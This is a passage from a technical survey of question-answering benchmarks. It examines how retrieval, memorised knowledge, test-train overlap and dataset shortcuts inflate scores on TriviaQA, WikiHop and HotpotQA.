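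Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, looked at even shorter pieces, merging small paragraphs into blocks of up to 400 tokens. On the web version, the first block of a document contained the answer 83.1% of the time, and the block that best matched the question by tf-idf contained it 85.1% of the time. A model could therefore skip most of a typical document and usually still have the answer in its input.

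The answer string often occurs in several places, and only some of them answer the question. For "Which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885?", one passage mentions Gordon repeatedly, but only one mention describes his death. BiDAF's original training treated a single occurrence as the right one. Clark and Gardner added up the probabilities of all occurrences, so the model could give the most probability to whichever fitted the question best. Handling the noise from distant supervision this way raised exact match from 50.2% to 56.2%, while choosing the paragraph by tf-idf raised it only to 53.4%.

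Reading several paragraphs separately creates another problem, because the scores from different paragraphs may not be comparable. Suppose the right answer scores 2 and the only other candidate in its paragraph scores 0. Ordinary training compares these two, gives the right answer a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88, and has little left to correct. But if another paragraph has no answer and its candidates score 5 and 3, the system will choose the candidate with 5. Clark and Gardner's solution, shared normalisation, puts the candidates from all the paragraphs in the denominator:

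p = e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.04

Training now raises the right answer's score and lowers the misleading 5.

The resulting system reached an F1 of 71.3 on the web test set, compared with 56.7 for the previous best, and 83.7 on the verified questions. It processed each paragraph separately and compared only the final scores, so it couldn't combine facts from distant parts of a document. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of a sample of questions needed more than one sentence, but the two sentences in their Wikipedia example are next to each other. Big Bird's gain of 5.2 points on TriviaQA suggests that longer inputs still help to some extent, but a system could do well on these long documents by searching them for the right paragraph.

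### Answering with no document

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5 to produce the answer from the question alone, without the documents. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put up to 64 example questions and answers in GPT-3's prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

| Model | Parameters | Closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA |
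|---|---|---|
| T5 | 220 million | 29.1 |
| T5 | 770 million | 35.9 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 43.4 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 50.1 |
| T5, extra pre-training on names and dates | 11 billion | 60.5 |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 42.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 51.6 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 57.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2 |

The T5 scores and the largest GPT-3 model's score are from the official Wikipedia test set, and the other GPT-3 scores are from the development set. The smallest GPT-3 model, which is not in the table, scored 7.0.

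A 3-billion-parameter T5 model without documents scored higher than BiDAF did with them on the same test set. With examples in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model also beat RAG, which scored 68.0 on that test set after fine-tuning and with Wikipedia to search. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 64.3.

The same GPT-3 model scored only 29.9 on the open version of Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions requires very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia. Another possible reason is that TriviaQA's questions and answers were already on public websites. Joshi and colleagues excluded those websites from the dataset's documents, but a web crawl used for pre-training may include them. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3 had seen most of the TriviaQA test pairs, but offers no direct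 evidence. If GPT-3 had seen them, its score would partly reflect memorized test answers.

As with InstructGPT, exact match understated how much T5 knew. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 of its Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong. They found that 40 were right and that another 17 were for questions nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source page. Correcting for these cases would raise T5's accuracy from the mid-thirties to about 58%.

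### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

Much smaller models can now match GPT-3 on TriviaQA. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy for six open models on four sets of factual questions. PopQA and SimpleQA are newer than TriviaQA and have more obscure or difficult questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, open version | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 36.7 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
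| Qwen3-4B | 52.3 | 24.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 68.6 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 2.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly higher than GPT-3 on TriviaQA with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although the scoring rules may differ. *Think Twice* (2026), the developers' report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives a similar range, from 38% to 70%, for those models and rival open models before instruction training.

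Some of a model's knowledge doesn't show up in these scores. *Beyond Math and Code* also reports results after 100 more training steps that rewarded answers supported by a text corpus. Llama-3.1-8B rose to 81.5% on TriviaQA and OLMo-2-13B to 81.3%. The models are unlikely to have learned many new facts in so few steps, so they probably made better use of what they already knew.

Scoring rules also affect the result. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 500 TriviaQA questions to check whether changes to a model have damaged its factual recall. It counts a response as correct if any accepted answer appears anywhere in the output, which can be up to 400 tokens long. A model that names two candidates could pass under this rule but would fail under exact match.

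The strongest models still have large gaps in less familiar areas. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge unrelated to the 2019 retrieval system of the same name, has 480 questions about particular occupations. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 62.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 60.3%. With web search, the leading models reached 78% to 80%. Newer models have since replaced both, but guessing on multiple-choice questions also inflates the closed-book scores. Models also struggle with everyday trivia in several languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that they averaged 46% on music questions and 60% on questions about places.

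On TriviaQA, retrieval and reading add little when a model can already answer most questions from memory. Suppose a retriever finds the evidence for 85% of questions, the reader answers 90% of those correctly, and the model answers the rest from memory with accuracy g. For the smallest GPT-3 model, g is 0.07 and the score is 0.07 + 0.85 × 0.83 ≈ 0.78. For the largest, g is 0.71 and the score is 0.71 + 0.85 × 0.19 ≈ 0.87. The evidence adds 71 points to the small model's score but only 16 to the large model's. A perfect retriever would add another 12 points for the small model and less than 3 for the large one.

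*NanoKnow* (2026) shows the same trend on Natural Questions, using three sizes of the open model nanochat. Adding a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest size and by 1.9 for the largest. The larger models had learned more of the answers in training, so the passage helped them less.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

A fine-tuned model can also get answers from the training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often this is possible on the open versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared answer strings automatically and found that 71.7% of test questions in TriviaQA and 63.6% in Natural Questions had an answer that also occurs in the training set. TriviaQA's rate is higher partly because it accepts about 14 names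 per answer.

Three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions with training questions that had similar answers, checking up to 50 for each test question. They found a training question that asked the same thing for 33.6% of the test questions from TriviaQA and 32.5% of those from Natural Questions. For example, the TriviaQA test set includes "Who, in the Bible, was the eldest son of Isaac?", and the training set includes a question about who his first born was. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only a word or two. The datasets' creators had removed exact duplicates but split the remaining questions at random, so reworded questions appeared in both the training and test sets.

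The table gives exact-match scores on all test questions, on those with a matching training question, and on those whose answer never occurs in training.

| System | Natural Questions: all | Repeated question | New answer | TriviaQA: all | Repeated question | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 34.5 | 67.6 | 87.5 | 42.8 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 24.8 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 29.2 |
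| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 19.3 | 57.9 | 80.4 | 31.6 |
| T5, 11 billion, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 67.3 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 81.5 | 0.0 |

The program in the last row, which only finds the training question most like the test question and returns its answer, did slightly better than the closed-book BART model. T5 was the best system on repeated questions in Natural Questions but got fewer than one in ten of the questions with new answers right. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test set, so they account for roughly 25 of T5's 36.6 points, compared with 23 of Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4.

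Memorised training questions explain only part of the drop. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in both the training and test sets, so questions with new answers tend to be about less common things and are harder anyway. The overlap also can't directly explain GPT-3's score, because its prompt contained only 64 examples. For fine-tuned models, though, g includes answers learned from the benchmark as well as facts learned in pre-training. The retrieval systems also lost much of their accuracy on new answers, so their published scores overstated how well they would handle new questions.

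### Facts too rare to remember

Models recall facts best when those facts appear often in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained relevant information.

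They then tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 25% for questions with about ten of these documents and over 55% for those with about 10,000. On Natural Questions, human annotators who could see the page were most accurate on questions with few such documents, so these questions are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that frequency causes the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, 100 at each level of frequency, and trained the model again on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that used to have many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, which the first model already answered poorly.

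Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy rises slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and estimated how many parameters a model would need to match people or a strong retrieval system. They give the figure as 10¹⁵ in one place and over 10¹⁸ in another. Both estimates assume that models keep learning facts at the same rate per parameter. Llama-3.1-8B scores 44.9% on Natural Questions, against 29.9% for the far larger GPT-3, which suggests that later training methods have improved this rate. Rare facts are still a weakness, as the low SimpleQA scores show, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, also conclude that failures on rare knowledge persist despite larger models.

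Retrieval helps most on questions that models are least able to answer from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions rose for facts of every frequency, but most for rare ones.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, such as "Who was the director of…?", made from facts in the database Wikidata. It measures each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and a GPT-3 model scored 19%. A model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat that GPT-3 model on these questions when it was given one paragraph found by Contriever, a learned retriever.

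Some correct answers on PopQA are guesses. Models can often tell a person's or place's country from the name, and accuracy on country questions was high regardless of how popular the person or place was. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) treats every correct closed-book answer as evidence of stored knowledge, including on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. This overstates what models know when they can guess the answer from a name.

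Retrieval can also introduce errors. On PopQA, adding one paragraph from Contriever corrected the GPT-3 model's answers to 17% of all questions but made its previously correct answers wrong on another 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it hurt.

Mallen and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the formula's terms. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 42% of questions (r). The model was right on about 84% of these (a) and about 10% of the rest (g). Without any paragraph, it would have answered about 22% of the rest correctly, so an unhelpful paragraph roughly halved its accuracy on those questions. Closed-book accuracy can therefore overestimate g in a retrieval system.

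The figures also show that memory and retrieval tend to fail on the same questions. Without a paragraph, the model correctly answered about 51% of the questions for which Contriever found the answer, compared with 22% of the others. Retrieval therefore often finds answers the model could already give from memory.

To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues had the model retrieve only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of fact. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated every question the same. But page views are not always available, and an ordinary question may not have one clear subject. Tang and colleagues describe a later method, Rowen, that needs neither. It runs the question through the model in different wordings and languages, or through other models, and retrieves only if the answers disagree.

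## WikiHop: combining facts from a small set of documents

WikiHop supplies all the documents along with each question, so systems don't have to search a corpus. Because of how Welbl and colleagues generated the questions, the task appears to require multi-hop reasoning, but a model can often find the answer without it.

### From a database fact to a question

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Welbl and colleagues take a triple such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India) and remove the object, which becomes the answer. They use only triples whose answer does not appear in the Wikipedia article about the subject. An automatic walk through Wikipedia then collects the documents and the candidates:

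1. The walk starts at the article about the gardens, whose opening paragraph mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea.
2. It continues to the articles about those two places, and then to the articles about whatever they mention. The walk is breadth-first, which means that it visits everything one link away before anything two links away. No chain is longer than three documents.
3. Anything on the way that is the object of some "country" fact becomes a candidate. The Mumbai article yields India, and the Arabian Sea article yields Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India again.
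4. The documents on the paths to all these candidates form the input, in random order. If the walk never reaches the right answer, Welbl and colleagues discard the question.

The wrong candidates are meant to be type-consistent, which here means they are all countries. Each also has its own chain of documents, so looking for the name of a country is not enough. A reader has to work out that the gardens are in Mumbai and that Mumbai is in India.

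Each document has about 100 tokens, so the average item has fewer than 1,400. *ETC* (2020), a paper on a long-input model, reports that 95% of items have fewer than 4,000 tokens when the text is split into smaller word pieces. A model that accepts 4,096 tokens can therefore read nearly every item whole. Welbl and colleagues used the same method to build MedHop, a much smaller set about drug interactions, from abstracts of medical research papers.

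### Clues that have nothing to do with reading

In the first version of WikiHop, which had 527,773 training questions, certain documents nearly always came with the same answer. If the article about London was in the input, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Welbl and colleagues measured this problem with a simple rule. For each document d in the input and each candidate answer c, the rule counts the training questions that had d in the input and c as the answer, then picks the candidate with the highest count. The rule scored 74.6% without using the question or the words of the documents.

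They then removed every question containing a document-answer pair that occurred more than 20 times, capped each answer at 0.1% of the data, and left out articles about the United States. The rule's accuracy fell to 36.7%, but only 43,738 training questions remained.

Filtering did not remove every clue that helps a system answer without reading the documents. On the filtered test set, a rule that picks the candidate most often correct for the same relation scored 38.8%, compared with 11.5% for random choice. BiDAF, which read the documents, scored 42.9%, only four points more than the rule. It was at a slight disadvantage because it had to extract the answer from the text without seeing the candidate list.

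Masking goes further by replacing the candidates' names with random placeholders. A placeholder stays the same within an item and changes between items, so a model can't learn that India is a common answer. The two rules dropped to 7.4% and 12.0%, no better than chance, while BiDAF rose to 54.5%. Masking also turns a name of several words into a single token and gives "US" and "United States" the same placeholder. Both changes make mentions easier to match, so the increase doesn't mean that BiDAF read better.

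### How many questions need two documents

One annotator got 74% of 100 development questions right. On 100 questions that other annotators had checked, human accuracy was 85%. Many of the errors come from the data. In their own sample of 100 questions, Welbl and colleagues found 20 whose answer did not follow from the documents or conflicted with them. In another 26, the documents supported more than one candidate. West Suffolk, for example, is in both Suffolk and England, but only one counts as correct.

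They also showed crowd workers each fact with the chain of documents leading to it, and asked whether the fact followed and how many documents were needed. Among the facts that a majority judged to follow or to be likely, 44.1% needed only one document. For example, the chain for the fact that Witold Cichy is a citizen of Poland runs from his article to the one about his home town. But his article already describes him as a Polish footballer, so a reader who knows that Polish people come from Poland doesn't need the second article.

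Annotators judged 74% of the facts to follow from the documents or to be likely, and 55.9% of those to need several documents, so only about 41% of the questions are both answerable from the text and multi-hop. Welbl and colleagues made a validated test set from the questions whose facts clearly follow and need more than one document, but later papers report scores on the full test set.

### Supplying only the chain to the answer

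BiDAF's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 81.2% when it received only the documents on the path to the answer, which suggests that selecting documents was harder for it than combining facts. FastQA, a simpler neural reader, also improved, from 35.8% to 65.3%. On the validated questions, BiDAF rose from 59.8% to 85.7%, about the same as the human figure. Welbl and colleagues concluded that learning to select relevant documents was among the most promising directions for future models.

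Part of the gain comes from having fewer wrong candidates in the text, and this part can be large. MedHop documents tend to mention only one drug each, so when names were masked, BiDAF could copy the only placeholder present, and it scored 99.3% on the answer chain. The WikiHop gain is probably a mixture of easier selection and easier elimination of wrong candidates, which the experiment cannot separate.

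A second test points in the other direction. Welbl and colleagues deleted all documents that mention no candidate, which usually removes the first link of the chain, such as the article that places the Hanging Gardens in Mumbai. If BiDAF were combining facts, its accuracy should fall sharply. It fell from 54.5% to 44.6% on the full test set, but only from 59.8% to 57.7% on the validated questions, and FastQA did slightly better than before. BiDAF evidently used some information from the first documents, but it got most of its correct answers without them.

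### Answering without documents, or from single sentences

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, asked whether WikiHop needs multi-hop reasoning. They trained a small neural network that receives only the question and the candidate answers. It turns them into vectors, scores each candidate against the question and picks the best one. It got 59.7% right on the development set, compared with 64.8% for the best published graph network of the time, which read the documents.

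The network probably learned what type of answer each type of question takes. For example, one item asks for a person's employer, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that is an organisation. The candidates were all supposed to be of the right type, but Wikidata's objects are evidently too varied to guarantee this. Here g is about 0.60, and reading the documents adds only about five points. On WikiHop g comes mainly from shortcuts in the dataset, whereas on TriviaQA it came mainly from facts that models had learned in pre-training.

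Chen and Durrett also trained models to pick a sentence that contains the answer. The models score each sentence separately against the question, so they cannot combine two sentences. The simpler model succeeded on 60.9% of questions and a version of BiDAF on 66.1%, compared with 6.5% for a random sentence. Picking a sentence is easier than giving the answer, because the sentence may name several candidates, and the models could still use clues in the candidates' names. Even so, the results suggest that one sentence is often sufficient.

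The list of candidates makes these shortcuts more useful. Two stronger readers, trained to choose from the list, scored 61.3% and 61.8%, barely above the network without documents. When Chen and Durrett removed the list and asked for a phrase from the text, the first reader's exact match fell to 24.2%. Part of that drop comes from crude training data, because they treated the first occurrence of the answer as the right one. They recommend that anyone using multiple-choice questions first check how well a model does without the text.

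### Graph networks: Entity-GCN

One WikiHop question asks which country Thorildsplan, a small park, is in. One document places the park in Stockholm, and another describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. Many researchers expected WikiHop to need a model designed to follow such chains, and several built graph networks for it. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018), for example, presents Entity-GCN.

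Entity-GCN first turns the documents into a graph. Every mention of the question's subject or of a candidate becomes a node, so each occurrence of "Thorildsplan", "Sweden" and "Denmark" gets its own node. Four kinds of edge connect mentions in the same document, mentions with identical wording, mentions that a separate program identifies as referring to the same thing, and all remaining pairs. Each node starts with a vector that the pre-trained model ELMo computes from the mention and the sentence around it.

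The network then passes information along the edges. At each of three layers, a node with vector h computes an update

u = f(h) + average over its neighbours j of f_r(h_j)

where f and f_r are learned functions, with a separate f_r for each kind of edge r. If two kinds of edge join the same pair, the network adds both messages. A gate a, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the update to accept:

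new h = a · tanh(u) + (1 − a) · h

Suppose one entry of a node's vector is 0.2, the update gives tanh(u) = 0.8, and the gate is 0.5. The new value is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Over three layers, information can travel along three edges. The network then scores every mention against the question and gives each candidate the score of its highest-scoring mention.

Stockholm has no node here, because it is neither the subject nor a candidate country. Information about it can enter the graph only through the ELMo vectors of nearby words.

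A single Entity-GCN model scored 67.6% on the test set and an ensemble of five scored 71.2%. De Cao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Original names | Masked names |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Without the graph | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| GloVe instead of ELMo, with the graph | 59.2 | 11.1 |
| GloVe instead of ELMo, without the graph | 51.2 | 11.6 |

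These are accuracies on the development set. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the last two versions cannot use the text around a mention. The one with the graph scores 59.2%, almost the same as Chen and Durrett's network without documents. When masking removes the names, accuracy with GloVe falls to the level of guessing.

The masked results are better evidence that Entity-GCN uses the documents' text. With the names hidden, it reaches 70.4%, and the graph adds 7.2 points, compared with 2.7 when the names are visible. De Cao and colleagues see this as a sign that WikiHop requires multi-hop inference. But the version without the graph, which scores each mention from its own sentence, gets 63.2% right, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on connecting mentions.

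Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2022), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning*, compared three graph networks under matched conditions, and the networks' best scores were 68.0%, 67.1% and 68.1%. They concluded that the information in the graph matters more than the architecture. For example, adding nodes for other named entities along the path raised Entity-GCN from 65.8% to 67.8%. Some of the remaining errors are answers that are less specific than the expected one. One model answered that Christopher Street is in New York, when the expected answer was Greenwich Village.

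### Long-input encoders without a graph

The next systems to lead the WikiHop leaderboard were general-purpose models. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) joined the question, the candidates and all the documents into one input of up to 4,096 tokens. The model, which started from RoBERTa, scored each candidate directly. It reached 81.9% on the test set, compared with 78.3% for the previous leader, a graph system. *ETC* reports 82.25% for a single model, and *Big Bird*, which extends ETC's design, reports 82.3%.

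Reading everything at once accounts for only a small part of this. Beltagy and colleagues tested mid-sized models on the development set after equal training:

| Model | Length of input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reading the documents in segments | 512 | 72.4 |
| Longformer, reading in segments | 512 | 71.7 |
| Longformer | 2,048 | 73.1 |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 73.8 |

With 4,096 tokens, Longformer scored 2.1 points higher than with 512, but only 1.4 points higher than the original RoBERTa. Starting from RoBERTa without further pre-training on long documents lowered Longformer's score by only 0.6 points. Most of Longformer's performance therefore came from pre-training on short texts, and a system that never processed a whole item at once already scored well above Entity-GCN.

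ETC and Big Bird still use some graph structure. They label the connection between each candidate and its mentions in the text, much like an edge in Entity-GCN. Removing this and other structural information from ETC lowered its accuracy on the development set from 73.2% to 70.7%. Longformer has no such labels, so they help but are not essential.

The leading scores also look suspiciously high for a test of reading. In the sample that Welbl and colleagues checked, the documents did not support the answer to 20% of the questions. A system that guessed on these with an 11.5% chance of being right, and answered every other question correctly, would score about 80 + 20 × 0.115 = 82.3%, which is about what the leading systems scored. Since many of the other questions have several plausible answers, these systems more likely answered some questions from regularities in the data or facts learned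 in pre-training than by reading perfectly. The estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 questions.

### How far the 2020 objection applies

Entity-GCN, Longformer, ETC and Big Bird all work on WikiHop without a separate retrieval model, so the claim by Tay and colleagues that successful systems often need one is mostly wrong for this benchmark. The closest thing to a retriever is in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (2019), where one model extracts chains of sentences from the supplied documents and BERT answers from the best chains. The first model selects from a few pages of text rather than searching Wikipedia.

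The complaint about pre-training fits WikiHop much better. Even Entity-GCN, whose trainable part is small, lost 5.9 points without ELMo. The complaint about computation is weaker. With the ELMo vectors computed in advance, Entity-GCN trained on 57.8 document sets per second on a single graphics card, against 12.5 for BiDAF. Longformer needed a large pre-trained model but very little engineering specific to WikiHop.

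WikiHop is a questionable test of long-context ability because its items are short and the names in them provide strong clues to the answers. The masked version would remove many of these clues, but the organisers report test results only for the unmasked version, so the leaderboard never measured the harder skill of answering without them. The problem is greater for current language models, which have usually been trained on Wikipedia and may have learned there that Thorildsplan is in Sweden. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) still uses WikiHop to test such models, but it supplies the relevant context at every step, so the models no longer have to select the documents, which was the hardest part for BiDAF.

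## HotpotQA with ten paragraphs: do the questions need two documents?

WikiHop's questions came from a database, and many needed only one document. For HotpotQA, people looked at two Wikipedia paragraphs and were told to write a question that required both. In the ten-paragraph version, the system receives both of those paragraphs, so r, the chance that the evidence is in the input, is 1 and the score depends on reading. This version tests multi-hop reasoning only if the system has to combine the two paragraphs.

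### How crowd workers wrote the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was hard to think of a meaningful multi-hop question. The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article usually links to related articles, so the team instead collected all such links and showed each worker the opening paragraphs of two linked articles. The article the link points to normally serves as the bridge entity. The team restricted these target articles to hand-picked categories, because countries receive links from too many unrelated pages and few workers can ask much about a technical subject like the IPv4 protocol.

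In one of the resulting pairs, the first paragraph describes *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun, and mentions that the band's singer, Andrew Wood, later joined Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. The second paragraph is about Mother Love Bone and reports that Wood died days before its album *Apple* was due. The question asks for the previous band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before *Apple* came out. A reader needs the second paragraph to identify Wood and the first to connect him with Malfunkshun.

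About a quarter of the questions are comparisons. For these, the team drew two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and asked workers to write a question comparing them. Some of these questions have yes or no answers, which makes them harder to answer from one page. For example, the Iron Maiden article is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but you need both bands' articles to answer whether they come from the same country.

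Workers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. The Malfunkshun question has five, spread over both paragraphs. Systems can learn from these sentences in training and are tested on whether they can find them.

### Which questions reached the test sets

Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions and sorted them by difficulty. They set aside 18,089 questions from workers whose sampled questions mostly needed one paragraph. They then trained a baseline reader on two thirds of the remaining questions and tested it on the other third, rotating until it had attempted them all. The baseline answered 60% correctly with high confidence, and those questions went into the training set. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, came from the rest.

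Scores on these sets are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of HotpotQA, at least for models like the baseline. But the filter did not select questions that need more hops. In hand-checked samples, the team judged 93.3% of the questions the baseline had answered to be multi-hop, against 92.0% in the development set. A question with a shortcut could still end up in the test set if the baseline missed it.

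### Ten paragraphs and a joint score

Yang and colleagues built the ten-paragraph input by searching Wikipedia with the question, using tf-idf over word pairs, and shuffling eight of the retrieved paragraphs, as distractors, with the two gold paragraphs. Joint F1 is calculated from joint precision, which is the product of the answer and supporting-fact precisions, and joint recall, which is the product of the two recalls.

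Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and marks ten sentences, including all five supporting facts. The answer has precision and recall of 1, and the marked sentences have precision 0.5 and recall 1. Joint precision is 0.5, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. A system that marks exactly the right sentences but gives an answer with no correct word has a joint F1 of 0.

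The 2018 baseline was a version of Clark and Gardner's reader with an extra component that classifies each sentence as supporting or not. It scored 58.99 F1 on answers, 66.62 on supporting facts and 41.37 jointly. Crowd workers reached an answer F1 of 91.40 on 1,000 sampled questions.

Distractors explain only a small part of that gap, since the baseline performed poorly even on very short inputs. On the development set, removing all eight distractors raised its answer F1 from 58.28 to 63.58, and giving it only the supporting sentences raised the score to 66.98.

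### Reading one paragraph at a time

Yang and colleagues judged that 6% of a sample of 100 development and test questions could be answered from one paragraph. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested whether one paragraph is enough, using a BERT model that cannot combine paragraphs. The model reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each and scores how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

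The one-paragraph model reached 67.08 F1 on the development set. The best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.76 on the test set, and several systems designed for multi-hop questions were within a point or two of the one-paragraph model. Chen and Durrett, whose work on WikiHop used single sentences, reported similar findings for HotpotQA in the same year. The one-paragraph model scored close to chance on comparison questions that need both paragraphs, so its success came mainly from bridge questions.

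People can also answer many bridge questions without both gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the eight distractors and only the gold paragraph containing the answer. These students scored 82.06 F1, while another group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.37.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The intended first step is to find that the reserve protects bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what made them answerable:

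| Kind of bridge question | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The reader needs both paragraphs |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Only one paragraph has an answer of the right type |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Part of the question is enough to identify the answer |
| Single-hop | 8% | One sentence contains everything |
| Faulty | 4% | The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous |

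The 27% here and the 92% that Yang and colleagues found measure different things. Yang and colleagues asked what reasoning connects the two gold paragraphs to the answer, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader given these ten paragraphs needs that reasoning. The second question is the one that matters for interpreting a score. Even so, questions with weak distractors might need both hops if the input contained more entities of the type the question asks for.

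Comparison questions are more often multi-hop than bridge questions. Using automatic rules, Min and colleagues classified 45% of them as multi-hop, 36% as possibly multi-hop and 17% as single-hop. Comparisons make up about 21% of the development set. Combining these shares with the 27% for bridge questions suggests that only 31% to 38% of all development questions need two paragraphs, though this estimate is rough because the bridge sample is small.

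### Better distractors

Choosing distractors that are harder to rule out only partly fixes the problem. Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs most similar to each question and kept the eight that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after retraining on questions with distractors chosen the same way. Requiring the distractors to be about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs lowered the retrained model's score only slightly more, to 58.42. Evidently the model could learn other cues for finding the right paragraph, without having to connect two.

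Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to block a shortcut that lets models answer some HotpotQA questions from one paragraph. One question asks for the headquarters of a company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked. One gold paragraph names his employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places that company's headquarters in Mumbai. None of the original distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai without knowing who Warrier is. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

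They blocked it in three steps:

1. They copied the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. They replaced the answer with a similar word, here Delhi for Mumbai.
3. They replaced the company's name with an unrelated article title, so that the copy no longer links to Warrier.

The input now mentions two headquarters, and only the employer's name shows which is right. Four such copies were added for each gold paragraph containing the answer, and ordinary distractors were removed to keep the total at ten paragraphs.

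Adding these paragraphs lowered the exact match of a baseline like that of Yang and colleagues from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer overlapped one of the added paragraphs. The same model trained to identify supporting facts fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00, which is some evidence that this training encourages a model to follow the chain of reasoning. Training on the altered questions raised the two models' scores on the altered test to 37.65 and 44.65, respectively.

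The copies are odd, and one describes a motor-racing circuit as an Indian technology company. This may explain some of the drop, though a reader that had found Warrier's employer would have had no reason to choose Delhi. The copies also cannot block shortcuts in questions where one gold paragraph contains the whole answer and its evidence.

### Answering the parts and removing a paragraph

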